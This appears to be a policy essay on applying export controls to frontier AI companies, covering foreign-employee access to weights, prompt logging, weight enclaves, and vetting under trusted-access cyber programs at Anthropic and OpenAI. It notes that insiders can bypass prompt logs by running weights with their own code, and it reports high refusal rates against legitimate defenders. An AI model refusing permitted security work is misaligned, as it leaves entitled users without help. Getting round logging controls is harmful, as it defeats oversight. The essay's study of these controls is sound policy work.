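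The deemed export rule currently places few restrictions on these companies. Because the control list no longer has an entry for model weights, a company can probably show its weights, training code and methods to most foreign employees without a license. That can change if BIS sends an is-informed letter, as it did in June, when Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the two Claude models, or if a model gives an employee an answer that is itself controlled technology.

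### What employees can reach

| Item | What someone could do with it | Closest thing in the furnace laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model elsewhere, without its safeguards | The furnace, if anyone could copy it onto a disk |
| Training code and unpublished methods | Train a comparable model | Drawings of the heating elements |
| Unreleased models | Get answers that a public model cannot give or would refuse | None |
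| Chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber evaluations | Read dangerous answers that testers have drawn out on purpose | The furnace opened for repair |

The least familiar item is the evaluations a company runs before releasing a model to check whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Testers ask what an attacker would ask, so they see any answers that would help an attacker. Employees may also get more out of an internal model than the public could get from a released one. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that internal models can be more capable than the public versions and may not yet have their safeguards.

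The same article reports that the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who used to classify items for DDTC, tested publicly available models from four leading US developers by asking them about several kinds of defense article. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plainly and did not try to get around any safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. Because civil penalties do not depend on intent, a company could owe one for an answer nobody there expected.

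### A control plan in three tiers

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security that every frontier AI company whose foreign employees might reach controlled information should have a technology control plan. Companies would vet people more thoroughly the more harm their access could do, which is the standard the government already uses to grade its own jobs.

| Who | Vetting |
|---|---|
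| Most employees | Immigration status and restricted-party screening |
| People who query unreleased models or run chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluations | A review of substantive contacts as well, modeled on the ITAR test for foreign defense companies |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and the guidelines officials use for security clearances, which weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and money troubles |

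Suppose the postdoc from the furnace laboratory takes a job at an AI company in San Francisco, writing software that spreads training across many chips. The company confirms that the postdoc is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa and screens their name. Because the job involves using an unreleased model to write code, the company also asks about travel, business ties and regular contacts in China. It finds nothing worrying and lets them start.

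A year later the postdoc wants to join the team that tests the model on chemical weapons, where some of the model's answers could be controlled technology. The company can apply to BIS for a license, but the application has to identify the technology by ECCN, and nobody knows what the model will write. At best, the company could list the entries that its test questions target. The ITAR are a bigger obstacle, because the company can't tell in advance which rules an answer will fall under, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that companies may have to keep some employees out of work designed to elicit weapons information. They would not bar those employees from the model itself, so the postdoc could still use it to write code.

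The rest of the plan follows the six elements that BIS looks for at universities.

| Element | University laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | The university withholds project funds until it approves the plan | A senior executive can hold up an evaluation until its plan is ready |
| Physical security | Locked room, blinds, reserved hours | Badge-controlled rooms for evaluation teams, stricter ones for systems that hold weights |
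| Information security | Encrypted folder with named accounts | Named accounts for code and weights, and a log of prompts and answers |
| Personnel screening | Citizenship and list checks | The same checks, with deeper vetting for riskier access |
| Training | A course before access | The same, with instructions for an unexpected controlled answer |
| Self-evaluation | Periodic audits and yearly certification | Audits that compare the staff list with door and computer logs |

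Companies may find the last element as hard as universities do. A team leader hurrying to release a model has the same incentives as a professor with a deadline, and employees probably change teams at least as often as students change projects. At El Paso, only an audit revealed how incomplete the staff lists were.

AI companies will soon have outside auditors, though not necessarily to check their internal access controls. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, with officials from President Trump's AI task force, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a timetable. By December 31, each must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says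 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The timetable implements an accord that the companies signed in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The accord has no penalties, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling it nonbinding. The auditors' stated subject is model safety, and whether they also check which employees can access the models will probably depend on the January standards. That check would add little work, since an auditor already inside the company would need only the staff list and the logs.

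### Why the company has to log prompts and answers

If the university's log shows that the wrong person opened the furnace manual, the university knows what that person could have read, because the file is the same for everyone.

A model's output depends on what each user asks, so a record of who used it doesn't show what information they received. Two employees might use the same unreleased model for an hour, one to fix a spreadsheet formula and the other to work out how to make a controlled heating element. A log of who opened the program would look the same for both. Just Security therefore advises AI companies to log employees' prompts and the model's responses. These logs deter misuse, help the company find violations, and provide the facts for a voluntary self-disclosure.

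A company that logs its employees' use of a model has a record of what the model disclosed to them. When an employee gets a design from the model, the company has the full text, the employee's name and the time, whereas a university has no record of a similar design sketched on a whiteboard. The log does not cover what employees say to or sketch for one another.

Logging does not prevent a release, because the employee has read the answer by the time anyone checks the log. Stopping the answer would require a filter between the model and the employee, but a filter that blocks dangerous answers would spoil an evaluation meant to find out whether the model can produce them. For those tests, the company has to rely on choosing the right testers.

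Reading the whole log would take a large staff. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 employees each send 50 prompts a day. A reviewer who spends a minute on each exchange can read 480 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need more than 200 reviewers. Software would have to choose which exchanges people read, and the company would miss any problem the software failed to flag.

Keeping the log also creates a risk, because if it contains a controlled answer, showing that answer to a foreign security analyst would also be a release. The company would have to restrict reviewers and system administrators in much the same way as testers.

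Prompt logs intrude on privacy more than anything a university control plan records. A door log shows that someone entered a room at nine, while a prompt log can show a half-formed research idea, a draft complaint about a manager or a medical question. An employee who is thinking of reporting misconduct might reasonably avoid using the model to prepare the report. Some researchers might stop asking legitimate questions about toxins because they don't want to explain themselves later.

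A company can limit the cost of logging by fully logging only unreleased models and sensitive evaluations, and giving staff an ordinary released model with much lighter logging for other work. It could delete most of the logged text after a few months and keep only the flagged exchanges for as long as export recordkeeping rules require. Logging only foreign employees would also save money, but it would single people out by citizenship and miss an American who passes on a model's answers.

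People who work directly with the weights can bypass the log by running the model with their own code instead of the company's usual interface. Logging therefore works only if the company also controls where the weights are kept and what code can run there.

### Compartments around the weights

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed design for this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that the research organization RAND introduced in 2024. It is meant to protect a model against the best-funded state operations, which the task force compares to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

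The design puts the company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network are weight enclaves, the only systems with direct access to the protected weights. Training and research on the model's inner workings happen there. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers therefore submit approved jobs and cannot run whatever code they like on the weights file. This also closes the logging gap if the approved code keeps the log.

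The enclaves also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Weights are a very large file and most answers are short, so the limit slows theft much more than ordinary use. In an invented example, if the weights took up two terabytes and the enclave could send out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy them, during which someone might notice. Thiergart and colleagues leave the right limit as an open question.

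Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. The rooms also require two authorized people at all times. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, which stop an employee from holding the door open for a colleague, as campus card readers cannot.

A network with no outside connections can't serve customers, so the full design suits only a model that the company keeps for its own use. Thiergart and colleagues have that case in mind because they expect a company close to automating AI research to earn more from using its best model than from selling access to it. A company that sells access could still adopt signed code, two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) also recommends limits on outgoing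 data, but notes that experts have not agreed on how to build them.

It is hard to say how much of this companies already do. Mitch and colleagues reviewed the security frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found that the frameworks drew on a mixture of standards. They also compared 126 measures for protecting weights with the main existing security standards and found no detailed standard for several of them, including monitoring how people interact with the weights. They say that some companies have reportedly started vetting staff but that details are limited. One of their sources is a 2024 press report that OpenAI was hiring someone to investigate its own employees.

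Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but its acknowledgments state that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and the draft says that some of its requirements depart significantly from current practice. Public universities publish their control plan templates, and some publish audits that reflect badly on them. AI companies have a fair reason to be more secretive, since publishing a vetting procedure would help a spy prepare for it. An auditor could check the procedure in confidence and publish only whether the company follows it.

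### What a private employer can find out

Thiergart and colleagues would vet more people, and more deeply, than the Just Security proposal would. They sort every position into five sensitivity levels. Employees at all levels would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long form used for government security clearances. Those at the third level would also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also have to give notice of travel, and weight custodians at the fifth would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

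This applies to Americans as well as foreigners, so it would cover an insider like Mascheroni at Los Alamos, whom a plan based only on the deemed export rule would miss.

A company can't check the government's intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough protection against a capable state. They also don't settle how to screen people who are not US citizens to the same standard, or whether close monitoring is feasible in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

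California law matters most because most leading companies are headquartered there. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act lets job candidates request a copy of a report an outside firm compiles on them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". According to Mitch and colleagues, California also bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application.

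The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated a week before the June letter, gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, as well as threat intelligence and joint security tests. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* stresses that the effort is voluntary. NSPM-11 does not specify what the vetting would involve or whether it would cover foreign employees.

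A year earlier, Mitch and colleagues had described three forms such help could take.

| Form of help | What the company learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full security clearances for people in sensitive roles | Whether the person has clearance | Only US citizens qualify |
| A tailored background investigation without a clearance | The findings, so that the company can decide | Congress or the agencies would have to create new authority for it |
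| Checking submitted names against security databases | Pass or fail | Old or incomplete records can flag the wrong person |

Clearances would not work for the foreign nationals whom the deemed export rule covers. The tailored investigation fits them best, and it resembles what the Department of Energy already does for Chinese visitors to its laboratories. Name checks are the quickest of the three to copy because the government has run them before. A former program for chemical plants screened workers against a terrorism watchlist and identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Passing a name check would not prove much, however, and the same is true of a clean indices check.

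Khawam and Schnabel favor government vetting partly because it eases the conflict with California law. The agencies would keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would remove a real protection for candidates. Someone the government has confused with another person could lose a job and never learn why, and such mistakes are more likely for people whose names are transliterated from other alphabets. Giving candidates the right to have a second official review an unfavorable recommendation would take little extra work and would not reveal any sources.

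### Foreign researchers and the talent objection

How much this matters depends on how many foreign nationals build these models. Just Security cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites MacroPolo's tracker of AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The tracker found that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions.

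None of these figures counts foreign persons in the legal sense. The 70% includes people born in Shanghai who now hold green cards and Americans who studied in Britain, but the deemed export rule doesn't cover either group. Companies don't publish the share of their researchers who are foreign persons. It must be lower than 70%, but it is probably still large. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. It suggested that developing frontier models might become illegal if the order's terms applied to every company.

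Before June, officials apparently considered barring foreign employees at US companies from frontier models, but industry pushback kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order, according to Just Security's account of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. The order on the two Claude models later imposed such a ban at one company, and employees elsewhere feared that a wider crackdown would follow.

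A control plan is much milder than a ban, but critics can argue that it also drives researchers away. Top researchers can choose between several employers and countries, and a company is less attractive if it asks about their parents, reads their prompts and keeps them off the most interesting evaluations. China recruits such people through programs such as Qiming, and it has also approached leading researchers with no ties to China. Publications by life scientists who had worked with China fell after the National Institutes of Health began its investigations, which suggests that scrutiny can do damage even when nobody is accused.

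Just Security acknowledges the danger but argues that a graduated plan is the way to avoid it. Most employees would notice little, and only people in a small number of roles would have to wait for licenses. The realistic alternative is having no plan, which is worse for foreign researchers because the company then has little to show officials who want to exclude them all. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish a clear framework for vetting, so that companies don't have to infer the rules from letters to their competitors.

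The reply is convincing about a ban but less so about the claim that most employees need only basic screening, because the middle tier includes anyone who queries an unreleased model. At a company whose programmers write code with its newest model, that could be most of the technical staff, and the group will grow as models do more of the work. A company could limit the tier to people who use a model without its safeguards or run sensitive evaluations, and treat ordinary coding with a filtered model as low risk.

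If it doesn't, the contacts review will mostly affect researchers from China, many of whom have family there. Khawam and Schnabel don't estimate how many would turn down a job over it. A company could count how many people refuse offers or resign after the review starts, and check how often the review has changed a decision about someone's access. If it almost never does, the company could drop the questions about family and keep the logs.

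## Vetting the customers of hosted models

An AI company knows much less about its customers than about its employees, which is why Anthropic switched two models off for everyone in June. Providers do vet some customers, most closely those who want a model that will help with hacking.

### Regions and owners

The broadest check is on the user's location rather than citizenship. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit use in certain regions, including China, but a Chinese citizen in Ohio may use Claude.

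Companies from regions where Anthropic bans sales got around the ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the ban to any organization whose ownership subjects it to control from such a region, wherever it operates. This includes organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services regardless of what its staff want, and that such customers might use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

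The result is stricter than export law for some customers and looser for others. A Delaware company that a Shenzhen firm owns outright is not a foreign person under the EAR, but it can't buy Claude. A Chinese engineer at an American company is a foreign person but can use Claude at work. OpenAI has also tightened access for high-risk organizations and jurisdictions, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, a post by Yubico, which makes login keys.

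### Identity checks

For some features, providers also check who the customer is. Anthropic does this through an outside firm, Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a person shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may check a company's details against official registration or tax records and run a risk screening. It accepts identity documents only from countries and territories it supports. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for someone to open many accounts under different company names.

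Neither check establishes whether someone is a foreign person. Both companies accept a driver's license, which does not show citizenship, and they mainly check the applicant, not every colleague who will use the account. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic still does not ask for either in its instructions for applicants.

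### Trusted access at Anthropic

A provider can't easily tell from a prompt whether security work is defensive. An engineer testing a patch and a thief may both ask for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Many defenders have therefore had high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with trusted access programs, which relax the filters for vetted customers.

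In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In June it added 150 more, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page describes a wider, three-tier scheme through which security teams have been able to apply for Mythos models since October.

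| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
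| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so approval changes the safeguards and not the model. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier. The program also leaves the biology safeguards in place, and life scientists apply through a separate program. BIS licenses are similarly limited, since the postdoc's license for the furnace manual covers no other technology.

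An owner or administrator of an organization's account submits one application for the organization, describing its security work. Defense Access applicants must attest that they use a second login step and replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team gives its name, leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

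Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. It warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also listed reasons for turning an organization down, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and a mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement customer base. The ITAR's contacts test is based on much the same concerns, but Anthropic applies them to the organization rather than to each person in it.

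### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work and accepts individuals. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, and only organizations can apply.

The tiers correspond to two layers of protection. OpenAI's systems screen requests before or after the model handles them, and the model has learned in training to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the screening on GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the learned refusals. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

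OpenAI measured the difference with its own set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore adds almost nothing for someone who writes exploits. Most defenders probably lose little by staying on Blue, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up.

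An organization fills in a form and passes a business check by Persona, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an approved organization doesn't get access until an administrator switches it on for particular people or projects. Red customers must also use single sign-on, so staff log in with their employer's account. When the employer closes a departing worker's account, the worker should also lose access to the model, without anyone having to tell the provider.

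### What providers monitor and what customers promise

Both companies monitor how approved customers use the models. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Software flags suspicious exchanges for people to review. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a version Anthropic is introducing that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

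On its application form, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company concedes that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a contract written under the program's earlier name, allows a customer to give access only to its own staff who have a valid need. The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved accounts. It must report suspected misuse immediately and tell OpenAI when the facts in its application change. If someone misuses the accounts and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on liability doesn't apply.

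### Releases the government has shaped

The government now influences who gets the newest models, mostly without published rules. Executive Order 14409 of June 2 set up a voluntary review of models before release. HSF Kramer notes that it expressly creates no mandatory license or permit. The order directs officials to develop criteria for identifying "covered frontier models" that pose higher cybersecurity risks.

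Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organizations while officials evaluated the security concerns, according to press reports that HSF Kramer summarizes. Few details are public. By August 10, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol, with its standard safeguards, to customers without Daybreak approval.

HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary in practice. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model, but Commerce still imposed the June order and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. A developer that cooperates can't be sure of avoiding such an order, and one that refuses is at greater risk.

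By mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received Mythos Preview in June.

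Universities complain about BIS, but they can read its control list and know when a decision is due. A developer's customers and smaller competitors can't do either here. Officials can reasonably keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the definition of a covered model.

### How the campus practices compare

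Some of what universities and laboratories do already has a counterpart at the two companies.

| Campus practice | Version for a hosted model | Does either provider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Project review | The customer states its intended use | Yes, both |
| Named host | An organization answers for its users | Largely, at both |
| End date on approval | Regular renewal | No published end date at either |
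| Technology control plan | The customer writes its own plan | Only in part |
| License conditions | Limits on use | Yes, both |

The review of intended use is fairly strict. Approval at either company covers only internal work, and an Anthropic customer that wants to serve clients needs a separate approval for each service, with sign-off from a company officer. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outsiders prompt the model directly.

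The clearest gap is in renewal. An API key at Anthropic may last only seven days, while the approval behind it has no published end date. Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw access at any time, but they first have to notice a reason to. OpenAI relies on customers to report changes, just as universities rely on professors to report new students, which worked badly at El Paso. OpenAI required existing individual members to meet new login requirements by October 1, which amounted to a single renewal. A similar check every year, with questions about the team and its work, would take little effort.

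The companies ask customers to attest to security measures, but they don't ask for a control plan that says who has access, on which machines, and how the customer will check. The nearest equivalent is the workspace, a separate area of an Anthropic account with its own members. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, access applies only to the workspaces an administrator chooses. If the organization exceeds its limit on users, all of those workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. An administrator who adds one person too many will therefore hear from the users who lost access, but a professor who forgets to update a staff list gets no such warning.

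Just as the postdoc may run the furnace without reading how to build it, Anthropic lets some customers benefit from Mythos without prompting it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior comes from direct access to the model, and that the risk is much lower when a user receives only a patch or a security alert. The company is therefore working with security firms to run Mythos inside tools that hospitals and utilities already use, where users can't ask the model for an exploit.

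### Making an organization answer for its members

The most promising practice to borrow is how BIS deals with a university. BIS reviews the license application, sets conditions, and holds the university responsible for who sees the manual, rather than supervising each person in the furnace laboratory. A provider could treat a hospital or a bank the same way, because the employer already knows things the provider would struggle to find out, such as who still works there and what their job is.

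The current programs include about half of this. They vet the organization, limit the accounts and make the customer liable, but they give much less guidance on how the customer should choose and check its people. Anthropic requires background checks for its two upper tiers, but the customer only attests that it does them.

OpenAI is more demanding with its own suppliers. Its *Professional services security measures* requires a subcontractor to screen the staff it assigns against the Treasury, Commerce and State Department lists, and to check their employment, education and criminal records. Contracts with Daybreak Red customers could include the same clause. Large companies already have screening software, and small ones could use the government's free Consolidated Screening List.

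Under a fuller version, the customer would provide a short control plan, name a person in charge and renew yearly. The provider or an outside auditor would then check the plan against the account's logs for a small sample of customers. Universities' experience suggests that this check matters most, because El Paso's lists looked complete before a check showed they were not.

A customer that would lose all access over one employee's misuse has a reason to hide it. BIS reduces penalties for organizations that report their own violations, and a provider could similarly remove only the offending employee when the customer reports the misuse promptly.

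Liability could also make employers overcautious about foreign staff. General Motors and Aero Precision both went further than export rules required, and a hospital with unlimited liability might decide that its foreign analysts are too great a risk. Immigration law gives people on temporary visas little protection against such decisions. A provider could reduce the problem by stating in the contract that it expects customers to base access on a person's job and conduct.

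If Commerce again issued an order treating the use of a model as an export, a private contract could not replace a license. The arrangement would work only if Commerce accepted it, as it did for the organizations on its June 26 list.

### A list of approved organizations or a test of headquarters

That list is one way for the government to regulate organizations rather than individuals. BIS chose another in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which depends on whether the company renting the computing power is based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also wrote it.

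The rule covers chips, not models, but the same test could apply to a restricted model. That test would treat these users quite differently from the June order and the June list.

| User | Order of June 12 | List of June 26 | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at a listed US hospital | License | No license | No license |
| Chinese citizen at an unlisted US hospital | License | License | No license |
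| Canadian at a Canadian software company | License | License | No license |
| Engineer at a company based in Beijing | License | License | License |

A list excludes everyone until an official adds them. That suits a model that officials consider dangerous in most hands, but Commerce would have to judge thousands of hospitals one by one. A headquarters test admits everyone except companies based in a few countries. A provider could apply it using the registration details it already collects, without asking for passports.

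The headquarters test is weaker against a company that hides its owners, and it doesn't stop an employee of an ordinary American firm from passing on what the model writes. A rule based only on a customer's own address would miss the foreign subsidiaries that led Anthropic to adopt its ownership rule. A test of headquarters and ownership seems enough for general models, but for models with relaxed cyber safeguards, a provider should also vet the organization and its controls.

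### A hospital security team of forty

Suppose a hospital network in Ohio has a forty-person security team that includes nine foreign nationals. Two of the nine have green cards, so export rules treat them like citizens. The team wants to use Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic restricts to vetted customers.

The hospital first decides who needs it.

| Group | People | Foreign nationals | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
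| Testers who try to break into the hospital's own systems | 6 | 2 | Red Team Access |
| Analysts and engineers | 22 | 5 | Defense Access |
| Managers, trainers and help desk | 12 | 2 | None |

The hospital uses Anthropic's Enterprise plan. On the cheaper Team plan, every user in the organization would get Defense Access. An account owner submits the hospital's registration details, shows a photo ID and describes the security work. For the testers, the hospital also gives the team's name, leader and size, its security certificate, its listing in the registry for its sector, and a redacted test report.

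Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, so the 22 analysts and engineers could begin that week. From December 15, Anthropic will require them to log in with a method that a fake login page can't capture. The testers might wait more than two weeks. None of the forty has to state a nationality. If each foreign employee needed a BIS license instead, they would face a wait that averaged 62 days in 2025.

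The hospital then writes its own control plan, though Anthropic doesn't require one. The plan lists the 28 users and their tasks, and puts the team leader in charge of adding and removing users. Each month the leader compares the list with the personnel records. Testers record who authorized each test and which systems it covered. Staff must also keep patient records out of prompts, because Anthropic will store the text for 30 days.

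In March, Anthropic's monitoring flags a tester who used the model to probe a supplier's server. The hospital finds no authorization for the test, suspends the account and reports what happened. Anthropic could see only that someone was probing a server, and the hospital might not have noticed without the alert.

Suppose Commerce issues another order like the one in June. Seven of the 28 users are foreign nationals, and two of those have green cards, so five people would need licenses. If the hospital had recorded who was a US person when it assigned the accounts, it could suspend those five within the hour and the other 23 could keep working. It could give Anthropic a list of permitted account numbers without sending any passports. The hospital would have to ask all 28 users the same question and keep the answers apart from their hiring files, as the Justice Department advises.

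This would require Anthropic to have a way to accept such a list and Commerce to trust the hospital's word, and neither condition was met in June. Universities already have that trust, since BIS relies on them to keep unlicensed people away from controlled technology and penalizes them if they fail.

### Objections

Critics can object that trusted access favors companies that are already large. Microsoft and Nvidia were among Glasswing's first members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the industry. Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its highest tier without a new review for current models, while newcomers must go through a review with the US government that has no target date.

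Anthropic can reply that the program grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 in two months, and that a small testing firm can now qualify for Red Team Access. The firm needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Those requirements are reasonable, but the easier treatment of early members is harder to defend. A renewal date for everyone would end it.

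Another objection is that independent researchers get shut out. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at each company, although some of the people who find serious flaws work alone. At OpenAI, that tier completed 2.0% of the hardest requests. The companies do have a reason for this limit, because a person working alone has no employer to check their work or answer for them. The national laboratories use hosts to solve a similar problem. A university or an open-source foundation could sponsor a researcher, give them an account in its workspace and take responsibility for what they do.

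Foreign researchers do better under these programs than they did under the June order. The organizations Anthropic added to Glasswing in June were based in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secure ISS, an Australian-owned security company, has announced that it joined the Cyber Verification Program. The ownership rule still shuts out everyone who works for a Chinese company, however harmless their work. Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion is a decent reason to exclude a company, but a weaker one to exclude a scientist who has left China.

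The most serious objection is that private firms decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Axios points out that they also profit from the decision, because selective access lets them sell models they consider too risky for general release. OpenAI's verification results "cannot be manually overridden", and the company gives no further details about individual decisions. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days but reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion.

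Government control would not obviously be fairer. In June it consisted of a private letter and then a list of approved organizations, and the review framework is still secret. A company at least has competitors, so a hospital that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. But there are only a few such companies, and they may all reject the same kinds of applicant. The companies could make their decisions easier to challenge by giving written reasons, letting someone outside the original team hear appeals, and publishing the number of applicants they refuse, by country and size. The outside auditors that the companies must hire by December 31 could check those figures, if the January standards give them that job.

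## What fails when every user must be screened

Anthropic and OpenAI vet customers who request special access and are willing to wait for it. The June order would have required Anthropic to sort every user of two models by nationality. Anthropic could not do this, so it switched both models off worldwide. A better sign-up form would not have solved the problem. A university can enforce the deemed export rule partly because it has few people to check and sees most of them every week, advantages that a mass-market provider lacks.

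### The arithmetic of checking everyone

In 2023 the export office at Southern Illinois University reviewed contracts, grant proposals, equipment and software purchases, sabbatical applications and conflict-of-interest statements, according to the SIU System's *2023 Export Controls Accomplishments*. Very little of a campus export office's work leads to a license application. Universities across the country filed only about 15 deemed export applications a year between 2016 and 2020.

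BIS processed 37,943 applications from all industries in fiscal year 2023 and approved 85% of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Hosted AI services operate on a much larger scale. Hundreds of millions of people use a general-purpose commercial model, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

As an illustration, if a provider had 100 million users and 1% of them needed a license, BIS would receive 1 million applications, or about 26 years of work at its 2023 volume. At the 2023 approval rate, about 850,000 of those applicants would wait and then be approved. 1% is a low estimate for an order like the one in June, which covered every foreign person. If half the users were foreign persons, the backlog would take more than 1,300 years to clear.

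BIS will not soon be able to fill that role. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, reports that the bureau handles a little over a hundred licenses a day and has lost many of its experienced licensing staff. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license. A million applications a year would send him about 4,000 each working day.

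In practice, BIS would never run such a queue. It would probably issue a general authorization for most users or approve whole organizations, as Commerce did on June 26. The arithmetic is therefore an argument against licensing users individually, and a much weaker one against controls on organizations.

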